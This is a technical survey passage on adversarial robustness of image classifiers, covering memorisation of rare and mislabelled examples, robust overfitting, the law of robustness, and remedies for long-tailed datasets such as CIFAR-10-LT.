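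*Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (Mousavi-Hosseini et al., 2024) studies labels that depend on only a few directions in the input space. If these directions are statistically independent of all others, the features that ordinary training finds also suit robust learning. Only the last layer then needs robust training, and the number of extra examples this requires does not grow with the input dimension. Photographs seem to break the independence condition, since Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found that fragile patterns in them also predict the class.

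Experiments show that some robustness does carry over to classes that were not attacked during training. Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*, trained networks on all of CIFAR-10 but attacked the images of only one class. They measured robust accuracy on the other nine classes with AutoAttack, for ℓ2 changes of size 0.5. It was close to zero without adversarial training, 17.1% when only cars were attacked during training, and 37.8% when only cats were.

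The benefit was uneven. Robust accuracy on cars was between 35% and 62% when training attacked one other class, compared with 85% when it attacked all classes. For cats, it was between 3% and 12%, compared with 41%. The most similar class was not always the most helpful: attacking cats made the networks more robust on trucks (53%) than attacking cars did (35%). If this pattern also holds within classes, difficult rare subpopulations may gain the least from common ones. But the experiment does not test scarcity directly, because each class that was never attacked still had 5,000 unaltered training images.

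*Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) is closer to the case of few examples. It takes a network that is already robust on one dataset and adapts it to another using only unaltered images. When the new dataset was small, this could give higher accuracy on both clean and adversarial images than adversarial training from scratch. Robustness can therefore transfer to a task with little data, at least when the features the robust network learned on the first dataset are useful for the new task.

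The results with generated images also count against the illustration's assumption that nothing carries over. If CIFAR-10 had the illustration's long tail and needed 40 examples per subpopulation, no method could exceed about 46% robust accuracy using its 50,000 images. Networks trained on images from generators that had learned from those photographs reached more than 70%. CIFAR-10 may have a lighter tail, or its subpopulations may need fewer examples, but some sharing between them is a likely part of the explanation. (The generators may also have benefited indirectly from other photographs.)

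However, the rest of the training set by definition gives too little help with highly memorised examples, even for clean accuracy. When Feldman and Zhang removed the influential CIFAR-100 images, the networks still classified 45% of the affected test images correctly, far above the 1% expected from guessing. Other training examples therefore help substantially, but not fully, with ordinary inputs. They could well help less under attack, since some of the shared features may be fragile. The premise that little robustness carries over is the hardest of the three to defend in its strong form, but it remains plausible that rare subpopulations benefit less than common ones.

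### Why average guarantees do not settle the question

The 2026 proofs that robust learning has the same worst-case sample complexity as clean learning may seem to contradict the argument about rare examples. They don't, because they bound an average over all inputs. Suppose that a classifier's average robust error is η and that a subpopulation has frequency p. Its errors on that subpopulation contribute p times the subpopulation's own robust error to the average, so

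$$\text{robust error on the subpopulation} \;\le\; \frac{\eta}{p}.$$

When p is smaller than η, this bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing. In the illustration, all but the eight most common subpopulations have frequencies below 1%. A classifier with an average robust error of 1% could fail under attack on every member of any one of the rarer subpopulations. It could instead fail completely on 500 subpopulations at once if each had a frequency of 1 in 50,000.

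The same inequality holds for clean error, so average guarantees are equally weak for clean accuracy on rare subpopulations. A bound on average error guarantees an error of at most η on a subpopulation of frequency p only if the bound is at most ηp. For a class of VC dimension d with a perfectly robust member, the worst-case bounds then require order d/(ηp) training examples. About d/η of these will belong to the subpopulation, which is the order needed to learn it separately. The bounds therefore don't account for anything learned from common subpopulations, and they can't show whether the robust error of a rare subpopulation is higher than its clean error.

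Feldman gives another reason why such guarantees do not capture the tail. A bound that holds for every distribution must also hold when all subpopulations are equally rare, and memorising a few of them then makes little difference. If there are 50,000 subpopulations that can have any labels, the VC dimension d is 50,000, so Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound on expected robust error, 60d/(n + 1), exceeds 100% until the training set has about three million examples. Yet on the Zipf distribution, the best learner reaches a clean error of about 15% with 50,000 examples.

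Researchers can hardly measure robustness on each rare subpopulation separately, because a test set of 10,000 images contains on average only 0.2 images from a subpopulation with a frequency of 1 in 50,000. To test the argument, they have to pool many rare subpopulations, for example by collecting all test images on which a memorised training image has a strong influence.

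## What adversarial training does with unusual examples

In ordinary training, a network can fit every training image, including rare and mislabelled ones, and still classify new images well. In adversarial training, a large enough network eventually classifies almost all its training images correctly under attack, but its robust accuracy on new images starts to fall before that point. Several groups have traced this decline to unusual training images, though they disagree about what makes those images harmful.

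### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named the decline robust overfitting. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, reducing the learning rate (the size of each training update) after 100 and 150 passes through the training images. Robust accuracy peaked shortly after the first reduction and then fell by about eight percentage points, while the loss on attacked training images kept decreasing. The same happened on three other datasets:

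| Dataset and ℓ∞ attack size | Highest robust test accuracy during training | Robust test accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Clean accuracy does not fall in the same way. In a similar CIFAR-10 run in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021), robust accuracy fell from a peak of 52.6% to 44.9% by the end, while clean accuracy rose from 83.8% to 84.8%.

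The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means using the version of the network saved when robust accuracy on held-out images was highest. Rice and colleagues found that this alone matched most of the gains reported for newer training methods. With the same architecture and attack, plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with the 56.6% published for TRADES. Penalties on large weights and two popular kinds of data augmentation did no better than early stopping.

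Larger networks were more robust both at their peak and at the end of training, but robust overfitting occurred at every size. When Rice and colleagues added the 500,000 unlabelled images from Carmon and colleagues, robust accuracy fluctuated widely late in training but did not decline severely. The best robust accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.8%.

The 47% that Schmidt and colleagues measured in 2018 is close to the end-of-training figure for CIFAR-10, so their network had probably lost several points of accuracy to robust overfitting. But even at its peak, the network of Rice and colleagues failed on 43% of attacked test images, so training for too long explains only a small part of the shortfall.

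### Fitting random labels under attack

Dong and colleagues tested how much a network can memorise under attack. They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label, so there was no general pattern to learn. TRADES still reached nearly 100% accuracy on the attacked training images, but standard adversarial training of the same network failed to converge.

The network therefore had enough capacity, and the failure came from the optimisation. The gradient of the adversarial loss depends on which perturbation is worst, and a tiny change in the parameters can make a very different one the worst. Dong and colleagues proved that this can increase the change in the gradient by as much as 2εK, where K measures how fast the ordinary gradient varies with the input. TRADES avoids the problem because its loss includes an ordinary term for unaltered images, which dominates at first, so the network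 memorises those images before their attacked versions. Standard adversarial training also succeeded on random labels when Dong and colleagues began with the ordinary loss and moved gradually to the adversarial one.

Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the training labels. Adversarial training pushes the network to be fully confident in the given label for every allowed version of an image. Some images lie so close to another class that full confidence is inappropriate for their worst versions, and the network can reach it only by memorising them. Two observations support this explanation. Robust overfitting did not occur when the perturbation limit ε was small. And when they trained two networks from different random starting weights, the same training images were hard for both, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between the networks' losses.

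Their remedy penalises the network for departing from a running average of its own earlier predictions, which keeps it from becoming overconfident on hard images. This raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training from 41.8% to 49.6%. They also tried a method that leaves out images with suspicious labels, and argue that it does worse because it discards training data. The difference was small, however. At its best, this method reached 49.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 50.6% for their own method and 47.7% for plain adversarial training.

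An image can be hard for reasons other than rarity, such as blur or a resemblance to another class, so a test of the argument about rare examples has to measure rarity separately from difficulty.

### Robust accuracy on atypical images

Xu and colleagues call a training image atypical if its memorisation value is above 0.15. About 40% of training images in CIFAR-100 meet this threshold, as do over 50% in Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) and over 10% in CIFAR-10. They call a test image atypical if at least one atypical training image has an influence above 0.15 on it.

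They then adversarially trained two networks on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8/255. Both learned to classify nearly all the unaltered atypical training images. Under attack, the smaller network got about 80% of these images right and the larger one nearly 100%. On atypical test images, clean accuracy rose to about 40% during training, but robust accuracy stayed near 10% throughout.

One would expect this if a single example can make a network accurate on a rare subpopulation without making it robust. But the comparison with typical images, on which the smaller network had 85% clean and 44% robust accuracy, depends on how one measures the drop in accuracy. The attack lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points on typical images and 30 on atypical ones. Of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack, it then misclassified about half of the typical ones and three quarters of the atypical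 ones. The second measure is fairer, because clean accuracy on atypical images was 40% and so couldn't fall by more than 40 points. It still doesn't separate rarity from difficulty, since an image that the network only just gets right is easy to attack whether or not it is rare.

A comparison of the same network at two points in training avoids some of these problems:

| Smaller network on CIFAR-100 (clean / robust accuracy) | All test images | Typical | Atypical |
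|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at its highest robust accuracy | 56.9% / 27.4% | 90.6% / 59.0% | 29.5% / 7.7% |
| At its highest clean accuracy, late in training | 57.8% / 21.9% | 88.3% / 51.0% | 40.1% / 8.3% |

Between these points the network fitted many more atypical training images. Clean accuracy on atypical test images rose by 10.6 points, but robust accuracy on them rose by only 0.6. Robust accuracy on typical images fell by 8 points over the same period, so overfitting may have cancelled some robustness gained from memorisation.

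Failure on atypical images probably makes only a modest direct contribution to poor robust accuracy overall, though Xu and colleagues suggest it could be an important reason. 40% of the training images are atypical, but Feldman and Zhang, using a slightly stricter threshold, found that memorised images strongly influenced only about 9% of CIFAR-100 test images. If the model were as robust on those test images as on typical ones, overall robust accuracy would rise by only about three or four points.

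### How a plate can make apples harder to recognise

Training adversarially on atypical images may also reduce accuracy on typical ones. Xu and colleagues trained networks on all the typical images, defined as those with memorisation values below 0.02, plus none, a fifth or all of the atypical ones. On typical test images, the smaller network's clean accuracy fell from 92% with no atypical training images to 85% with all of them, and its robust accuracy fell from 52% to 44%. In ordinary training, the atypical images did not cause this drop, and on CIFAR-100 they helped slightly.

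The proposed cause is that some atypical images look like members of another class. One CIFAR-100 image labelled "plate" shows a round object that closely resembles an apple. An ordinary network can memorise this image using an incidental detail. Adversarial training makes small details unreliable, so the network has to use the features a person would notice, which apples also have. If the network learns to associate those features with plates, it will confuse the two classes.

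As evidence, Xu and colleagues report that the network's internal representations of different classes moved closer together as they added atypical images, with their measure of distance falling from 0.66 to 0.59. The formula they print is for similarity, which would reverse the meaning, but this is probably a mistake. They did not show that removing only the images that resemble another class would undo the damage.

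Their remedy, benign adversarial training, gives such images less influence. If the network currently misclassifies an attacked atypical image and assigns probability q to the most likely wrong class, the image's weight in the training loss becomes

$$w = e^{-\alpha q}.$$

With α = 1, the weight never falls below 0.37, so the method reduces the influence of harmful images without removing them. A second term in the loss keeps the representations of typical images from different classes apart. The trained network reached 59.5% clean accuracy and 27.3% robust accuracy on all test images. Early stopping gave the same robust accuracy but 2.6 points less clean accuracy. Robust accuracy on atypical images was still 8.7%.

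The way Xu and colleagues selected test images makes the harm harder to interpret. They removed from the typical group every test image that an ordinary network classified correctly less than 80% of the time, which raises accuracy on this group. They also removed every image on which an atypical training image had an influence above 0.02. These are the test images that atypical training images help most, so the experiment could detect harm much more easily than benefit. Selection alone cannot explain the harm, because no harm appeared on the same group under ordinary training. But the influence values come from ordinary training, and an adversarially trained network may depend on different examples.

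The 52% and 44% figures also come from the end of training, when robust overfitting is worst. The early-stopped network in the table was trained on all of CIFAR-100 and had 59% robust accuracy on typical images, so stopping early improved robust accuracy on these images more than leaving out every atypical one. Xu and colleagues also note that accuracy on typical images declined slightly late in training even without atypical images. Atypical images seem to make robust overfitting worse, but they are not its only cause.

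### Training images that robust networks fail to fit

The networks of Xu and colleagues fitted nearly all their atypical training images, but Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) report in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that robust training leaves rare and mislabelled images unfitted. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training classified 99.98% of the training images correctly. This fell to 97.2% with adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks of size 0.25, and to 86.0% with training against attacks of size 1. The images that only the robust network got wrong had higher memorisation values than average.

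The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because how much of the training data a network fits depends on its size, the strength of the attack and the length of training. Atypical images are usually among the last it learns, so stopping early leaves many of them unfitted and lowers clean accuracy on similar test images.

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, published in May 2026, Lee and Chung looked for CIFAR-10 training images that robust networks consistently fail to learn. They trained 60 networks for each of four architectures, with ten random starts for each of six training methods, and evaluated each network at its peak robust accuracy. They call an image robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks misclassify it.

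| Architecture, from small to large | Images that all 60 networks misclassify | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 18.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 3.4% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 3.1% |

Lee and Chung selected these hard images by the networks' errors and did not relate them to memorisation values, so they have not shown that the images are rare. The result of Sanyal and colleagues suggests that some of them probably are, but the set would also include ambiguous and mislabelled images.

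Under standard adversarial training, the number of images that all ten networks got wrong fell by more than four fifths, from 13,898 with the smallest architecture to 2,608 with the largest, although the training data stayed the same. If a shortage of similar examples were all that made an image unlearnable, a larger network should not help so much. The decline supports Lee and Chung's preferred explanation, that small networks lack the capacity to represent some robust features. The training method also matters, since the number fell only from 11,926 to 9,682 when the networks learned by imitating one particular robust teacher.

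Lee and Chung's theorem about memorised noise, mentioned earlier, explains how a few unlearnable examples can ruin robustness on all the others. In their model, each input consists of several patches. One patch contains a signal that reveals the label, and the rest contain random noise. Most examples carry a signal that the network can learn, but a handful carry a different signal to which the network is blind. Training then goes through three stages:

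1. The network learns the common signal, and the loss on the ordinary examples falls.
2. The updates from ordinary examples shrink, so the few unlearnable examples dominate the remaining ones.
3. The network can't use their signal, so it reduces their loss by memorising the noise in at least one of them.

The memorised noise makes the model vulnerable on every new input. An adversary can add a faint copy of the noise pattern, and because the pattern spans very many coordinates, the small changes add up to a response that outweighs the signal. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, noisy weights made a classifier vulnerable in the same way. If every example carries the common signal, this vulnerability does not arise and robust error tends to zero.

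Two assumptions limit what the theorem can explain. First, it assumes a network that cannot detect the second signal, so the proof shows what follows from limited capacity but not that real networks are limited in this way. Second, the adversary can alter only the signal patch during training but can also alter the noise at test time. Real adversarial training would also attack the noise patches, which might make the network rely on them less.

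Experiments on CIFAR-10 match the theorem's main prediction. Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of a training set of learnable images with unlearnable ones, and robust overfitting grew with the share replaced. In another test, networks learned from a robust teacher's probabilities instead of fixed labels. By the end of training, robust accuracy had fallen an average of 7.2 points from its peak when the teacher was confident on the unlearnable images, but only 0.5 points when it was uncertain about them. This also fits Dong and colleagues' view that excessive confidence on hard images drives robust overfitting.

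Experiments by Sanyal and colleagues suggest that labeling unusual groups separately can also help a network with them. They trained a network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and then merged its outputs into the dataset's broader categories. It made fewer errors than a network trained directly on the broad categories, at every attack size they tried. Neither network had adversarial training, so the gain came from the finer labels.

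### Memorised label noise

Memorising a wrong label can only do harm, whereas memorising a rare image can also help. Sanyal and colleagues proved how much harm memorising wrong labels can do when a model is under attack.

Suppose that K small balls of radius ρ together contain a share c₁ of all inputs, that each ball contains inputs of only one class, and that each has a probability of at least c₂/K. Each training label is wrong with probability η. If the number of training examples satisfies

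$$n \;\ge\; \frac{K}{\eta\,c_2}\,\ln\frac{K}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the training set perfectly has a robust error of at least c₁ against changes of size 2ρ.

A given ball receives no mislabelled training example with probability at most e^(−nηc₂/K), which is no more than δ/K under the condition on n. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every ball contains a mislabelled example. Any input in a ball is within 2ρ of that example, so the adversary can move the input onto it, where the classifier gives the wrong answer. With 1,000 equally likely balls that cover all inputs, 1% wrong labels and δ = 5%, about 990,000 examples are enough to make every input vulnerable. Here more data makes a perfectly fitting classifier less robust, because it memorises the wrong labels in each new batch, though its clean error can still be close to zero.

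Photographs do not satisfy the theorem's conditions at the usual attack sizes. The theorem needs training images so dense that the adversary can turn a test image into one of them, and Prach and Lampert's estimates for CIFAR-10 indicate that the images are far too sparse for that. At these attack sizes, a memorised label can matter only if it changes the network's answers over a wider region than the training image itself. According to *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022), which strengthens the theorem, the tendencies built into a class of classifiers can make the effect of label noise much stronger. In its experiments, human labelling mistakes did less harm than uniformly random errors at the same rate.

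Adversarial training somewhat reduces how many wrong labels a network memorises. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images. About 8,100 of these 9,000 images would have received a wrong label. An ordinary network fitted all of the random labels. An adversarially trained network failed to fit 997 training images, 994 of which had been relabelled, so it still memorised roughly seven out of eight wrong labels.

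### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Label noise is also central to the law of robustness, a theorem about the size a model needs to fit its training data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest rate at which the model's output changes as the input moves. Let n be the number of training examples, d the dimension of the inputs, p the number of parameters and σ² the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label once the input is known. If a model's mean squared training error is below σ² by some margin κ, then with high probability, up to logarithmic factors,

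$$L \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

A model with about n parameters can fit the data, but L must then be of order √d. To keep L bounded as the dimension grows, the model needs about nd parameters.

The argument is easiest to follow for random labels of ±1. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, a property of Gaussian and many other high-dimensional distributions which implies that a smooth function is nearly constant over most inputs. So a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot be close to +1 on many inputs and close to −1 on many others. At least one of these two sets of inputs has probability at most about e^(−d/L²). The chance that one fixed function fits n random labels is then about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L², which gives the stated bound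 on L.

The bound is nearly the best possible. When the training inputs are well separated, a sum of n smooth bumps, one centred on each input and scaled by its label, fits all the training labels with a bounded L and needs only n(d + 1) numbers.

The law implies that a model of fixed size has more difficulty fitting noisy data smoothly as the number of examples n increases, since the smallest possible L grows as √n. This agrees with the experiments on extra images, in which networks had to be larger to make full use of the additional data. The law also gives a reason for early stopping, because the bound applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke cite Rice and colleagues' results as confirmation.

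They tentatively apply the law to real images by treating the difficult part of a dataset as its noise. For MNIST, they assume an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which implies that a robust model needs one to ten million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. For ImageNet, they estimate that good robust models need 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the robust networks of the time had. They call these comparisons highly speculative, and the ImageNet figure depends almost entirely on the assumed dimension. They also mention an estimate of about 40 dimensions for ImageNet, which would require only about 560 million parameters. By the same reasoning, Prach and Lampert's estimate of 28 dimensions for CIFAR-10 gives 1.4 million parameters, fewer than the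 smallest network of Bartoldson and colleagues had. If that estimate is right, network size alone does not explain why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 remains low.

The original law concerns numerical predictions. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) prove a version for classifiers, replacing the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. If even the best classifier in a finite class makes some errors, any classifier in the class with training error clearly below that best error rate has an average distance of at most order √(p/(nd)), where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers. The bound has a further term that matters only in low dimension. A large average distance again requires p to be about nd. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances.

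None of these bounds guarantees that a large model will be robust. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one kind of model remained non-robust at every size, while another became as smooth as the law allows once it had about nd parameters. A strong bound also requires some assumption about the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption, and for arbitrary bounded data the lower bound on L then grows only as n^(1/d), which is about 1.5 for 50,000 examples in 28 dimensions.

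The law is about fitting training data, and its link to robust generalisation is still weak. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, show that if a model's training error is below the noise level by κ, its robust squared error on new inputs exceeds that on the training set by at least

$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\kappa}+L\rho\big)^2,$$

where ρ is the size of the attack. This lower bound is largest when ρ is zero and shrinks as the attack grows. It reflects the fact that nobody can predict noise in new labels, with or without an adversary, so it doesn't explain why the generalisation gap is so much larger for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy.

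The extension most relevant to rare examples covers mixtures of subpopulations that differ in how strongly they satisfy isoperimetry. Bubeck and Sellke's bound for a mixture depends on its worst component, so one irregular subpopulation could weaken the bound for the whole dataset. Peter's bound instead depends on an average weighted by frequency, so a rare subpopulation has little effect. But the proof requires thousands of training examples per subpopulation. With its unoptimised constants, the 50,000 subpopulations in the earlier long-tail illustration would require more than three billion examples in total, whereas most of them have one example or none.

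## Classes with few training images

When a whole class is small, rather than a subpopulation within a class, the labels identify the rare examples, and the test set can still contain as many images of that class as of any other. Several groups have used datasets with small classes to measure the robustness of adversarially trained networks on those classes and to test remedies. Much of the weakness they found comes from the imbalance between classes rather than from the shortage of images itself.

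### Long-tailed versions of CIFAR

Researchers build a long-tailed dataset by deleting training images from a balanced one. Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, give the usual formula. With C classes numbered from 0 to C − 1, the number of images kept from class i is

$$n_i = n_{\max}\,K^{-i/(C-1)} .$$

The imbalance ratio K is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. CIFAR-10-LT usually has K = 50, so it keeps all 5,000 training images of airplanes, about 3,240 of cars, and so on down to 100 of trucks. The total is about 14,000 images, more than a third of them airplanes. CIFAR-100-LT usually has K = 10, with class sizes from 500 down to 50 and about 19,600 images in total. The test sets normally stay balanced.

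### Accuracy on common and rare classes

*Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) was the first study of adversarial training on long-tailed data, where some classes have far fewer images than others. On CIFAR-10-LT, ordinary training gave 77.2% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255. Adversarial training gave 62.3% clean accuracy and 28.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. With ordinary training, clean accuracy was already lower on rare classes than on common ones, and adversarial training widened the gap.

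Zhao and colleagues report average accuracy over all classes and over the rarest 80% of classes, from which the average for the most common 20% can be calculated. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10-LT, the two most common classes averaged 97% accuracy on clean images and 79% against a 20-step PGD attack, while the other eight averaged 46% and 13%. On CIFAR-100-LT, the 20 most common classes averaged 60% and 24%, and the other 80 averaged 39% and 13%.

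*Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) reports a network with an overall accuracy of 52.7% on unaltered images and 29.3% on attacked ones. For trucks, the rarest class, those figures were only 12.7% and 1.0%.

Rarity doesn't explain all of these differences, because the classes also differ in difficulty. Even on balanced CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found much lower robust accuracy on birds, cats and deer than on the other classes. In CIFAR-10-LT, all three are among the eight rarer classes, while the two most common classes, airplanes and cars, are comparatively easy.

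### Whether adversarial training makes rare classes less robust

Cho and colleagues argue that adversarial training can leave a rare class less robust than ordinary training would. In their model, each of d coordinates is Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, and the class y = +1 is r times as common as y = −1. The best linear classifier gives every coordinate the same weight, so the learner only has to choose a bias b, a constant that favours the common class. With the weights scaled to length 1, the robust error on the rare class is

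$$\Phi\big(-\sqrt d\,(\eta-\varepsilon)+b\big),$$

and the values of b that minimise overall clean and robust error are

$$b_{\text{clean}}=\frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt d\,\eta},\qquad b_{\text{robust}}=\frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt d\,(\eta-\varepsilon)} .$$

The second bias is larger because an adversary weakens the evidence in the input, and the weaker the evidence, the more a classifier must favor the common class to minimize its overall error. When √d·η = 2, ε = η/2 and r = 50, moving from the first bias to the second lowers the overall robust error from 3.3% to 1.8% but raises the rare class's robust error from 49% to 83%. With no bias, both classes would have a robust error of 16%.

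The two classifiers have identical weights, so in this model adversarial training harms the rare class only by misplacing the boundary. The model also has no fragile features, which makes its ordinary classifier fairly robust, unlike ordinary image networks. At 8/255, the ordinary network of Wu and colleagues had 0.00% robust accuracy over the whole test set, and therefore on every class, so adversarial training cannot lower robust accuracy on any class.

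The supporting experiment by Cho and colleagues used a much weaker attack, of 2/255. Under this attack, the ordinary network did better than the adversarially trained one on the rarest CIFAR-10-LT classes. This is plausible because a network that recognises few unaltered images of trucks cannot recognise many attacked ones, however small the attack. The claim therefore holds for weak attacks and for adversarial training that does not correct for class imbalance.

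### Correcting for class frequency

The simplest remedy, reweighting, multiplies the loss on rare classes by a larger factor. In tests by Wu and colleagues, reweighting raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 28.2% to 29.0%. Showing images from rare classes more often during training lowered accuracy to 24.3%.

Adjusting the margins between classes works better. Balanced softmax changes how the network's scores z become probabilities during training:

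$$p(y\mid x') = \frac{n_y\,e^{z_y}}{\sum_i n_i\,e^{z_i}} .$$

This adds log nᵢ to the score of each class, which raises airplane scores by log 50, or about 3.9, relative to truck scores. To fit the training trucks, the network has to learn truck scores high enough to overcome this difference. At test time log nᵢ is no longer added, but the network still gives trucks the higher scores it learned.

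RoBal, the method of Wu and colleagues, combines this correction with normalised features, extra margins for common classes and a TRADES penalty. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (Yue, Mou and colleagues, 2024) showed that balanced softmax alone does about as well. Both reached 29.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 26.8% for plain adversarial training. RoBal led by four points under PGD, probably because its normalised features weaken the gradients that PGD follows.

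A result from Wu and colleagues shows that little of this improvement comes from learning anything new. They subtracted a multiple of log nᵢ from the scores of a network that had already finished standard adversarial training. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.3%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 28.2% to 30.5%. Making the same correction throughout training gave 74.5% and 30.6%. The uncorrected network could already tell rare classes apart much better than its answers suggested, at least on unaltered images, but the correction improved robust accuracy much less.

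### Three more elaborate remedies

Cho and colleagues first train a teacher network adversarially on a balanced subset of the data. On CIFAR-100-LT, this subset has 250 images per class, which they get by discarding images of common classes and repeating images of rare ones. They then train a second network of the same design on the full dataset with balanced softmax, adding a loss term that pulls its outputs on attacked images towards the teacher's outputs on the unaltered ones.

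On the ten rarest classes of CIFAR-100-LT, Cho and colleagues' method reached 17.9% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 12.4% for balanced softmax alone. Accuracy on the other 90 classes also rose, from about 18.7% to 22.9%. When they divided the classes into ten groups by size, their method did best in every group except the most common, where RoBal did better.

Their headline gain for CIFAR-10-LT, 20.3 points on trucks, shrinks to 3.8 points when each network is taken at its best point in training. The larger figure compares networks at the end of training, when RoBal's robust accuracy on trucks had fallen from 33.1% to 15.9%. Robust overfitting seems to hurt rare classes most. With balanced softmax, robust accuracy fell late in training from 35.9% to 29.4% overall and from 22.0% to 8.7% on trucks, a decline the teacher nearly prevented.

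*TAET* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divides training into two stages. For the first 40 of 100 passes through the data, the network trains on unaltered images with the ordinary loss. It then trains on adversarial images with a loss that counts every class equally, penalises differences between the classes' average losses and puts extra weight on whichever classes currently have the highest loss. This also helps classes that are hard but not rare, such as cats.

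At an imbalance ratio of 10, Wang and colleagues report robust accuracies of 27% on trucks and 36% on ships, compared with 19% and 22% for balanced softmax. These percentages are consistent with a long-tailed test set containing only 100 trucks, in which case each percentage point on trucks is a single image. They also evaluated all methods at the end of training, which favours any method that reduces robust overfitting. The first stage added about seven points of clean accuracy but only one of robust accuracy.

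In *Taming the Long Tail*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give rare classes larger perturbations during training. If K_y is the size of the largest class divided by that of class y, the perturbation limit for class y is

$$\varepsilon_y = (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon + \alpha\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{\log K_y}}{\text{average of }\sqrt{\log K}\text{ over the training images}} .$$

With α = 0.3 on CIFAR-10-LT, the limit is 5.6/255 for airplanes and about 13/255 for trucks, and the average over all training images stays at 8/255. The limits grow gradually from zero early in training so that the attacked images don't change too abruptly between updates.

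Larger perturbations move more of the rare class's attacked images close to the boundary, and these images shift the boundary towards the common class. For two Gaussian classes, Zhang and colleagues prove that suitable perturbation limits exactly cancel the effect of imbalance if the classes are far enough apart. In the worked example above, with r = 50, the classes are too close together for any limits to do this.

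Zhao and colleagues retrained most of these methods in the same setting, but not the balanced teacher. The class-specific perturbations in the table are added to standard adversarial training, without balanced softmax.

| CIFAR-10-LT, K = 50 | Clean, 2 commonest classes | Clean, 8 rarest | Robust (PGD), 2 commonest | Robust (PGD), 8 rarest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 97% | 46% | 79% | 13% |
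| Balanced softmax | 93% | 64% | 69% | 23% |
| RoBal | 90% | 68% | 61% | 27% |
| Two-stage training | 88% | 60% | 62% | 26% |
| Perturbation sizes set by class | 96% | 47% | 80% | 19% |

The first three remedies in the table raised robust accuracy by 10 to 14 points on the rare classes and lowered it by 10 to 18 on the common ones. Average accuracy still rose, because eight of the ten classes count as rare. Class-specific perturbations helped the rare classes less but did not reduce accuracy on the common ones. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, adding these perturbations to balanced softmax also raised overall accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.6% to 37.5%.

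Zhao and colleagues' own method shows the trade-off between robustness on rare and common classes most clearly. It identifies which common classes the model mistakes each rare class's attacked images for, and requires an extra margin only between those pairs. In one comparison, this margin raised robust accuracy on the eight rarer classes from 24.6% to 27.1%, but the overall averages imply that it lowered robust accuracy on the two most common classes from about 79% to 66%.

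None of these methods adds new training images of trucks. Balanced softmax and pairwise margins mainly move the boundary between classes. The balanced teacher does more, since it improved nearly all groups of classes, but it does so by making better use of the same images. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) similarly rearranges what the network has learned, by spacing the classes evenly in its internal representation.

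### Augmented and generated images

Yue and colleagues found that data augmentation improves robustness on long-tailed data, although augmentation alone had brought essentially no gain on balanced CIFAR-10. They applied randomly chosen transformations, such as rotations and changes of brightness, to the training images. Adding this to balanced softmax raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.8% to 34.2% on CIFAR-10-LT. With a larger network and a different augmentation method, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 37.2%. The gains were greatest on the five rarest classes.

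The benefit seems to come from using a variety of transformations. Only one of the 14 types helped when used alone. Robust accuracy rose as Yue and colleagues allowed more types, and three that did harm alone were still useful in combination with the other eleven.

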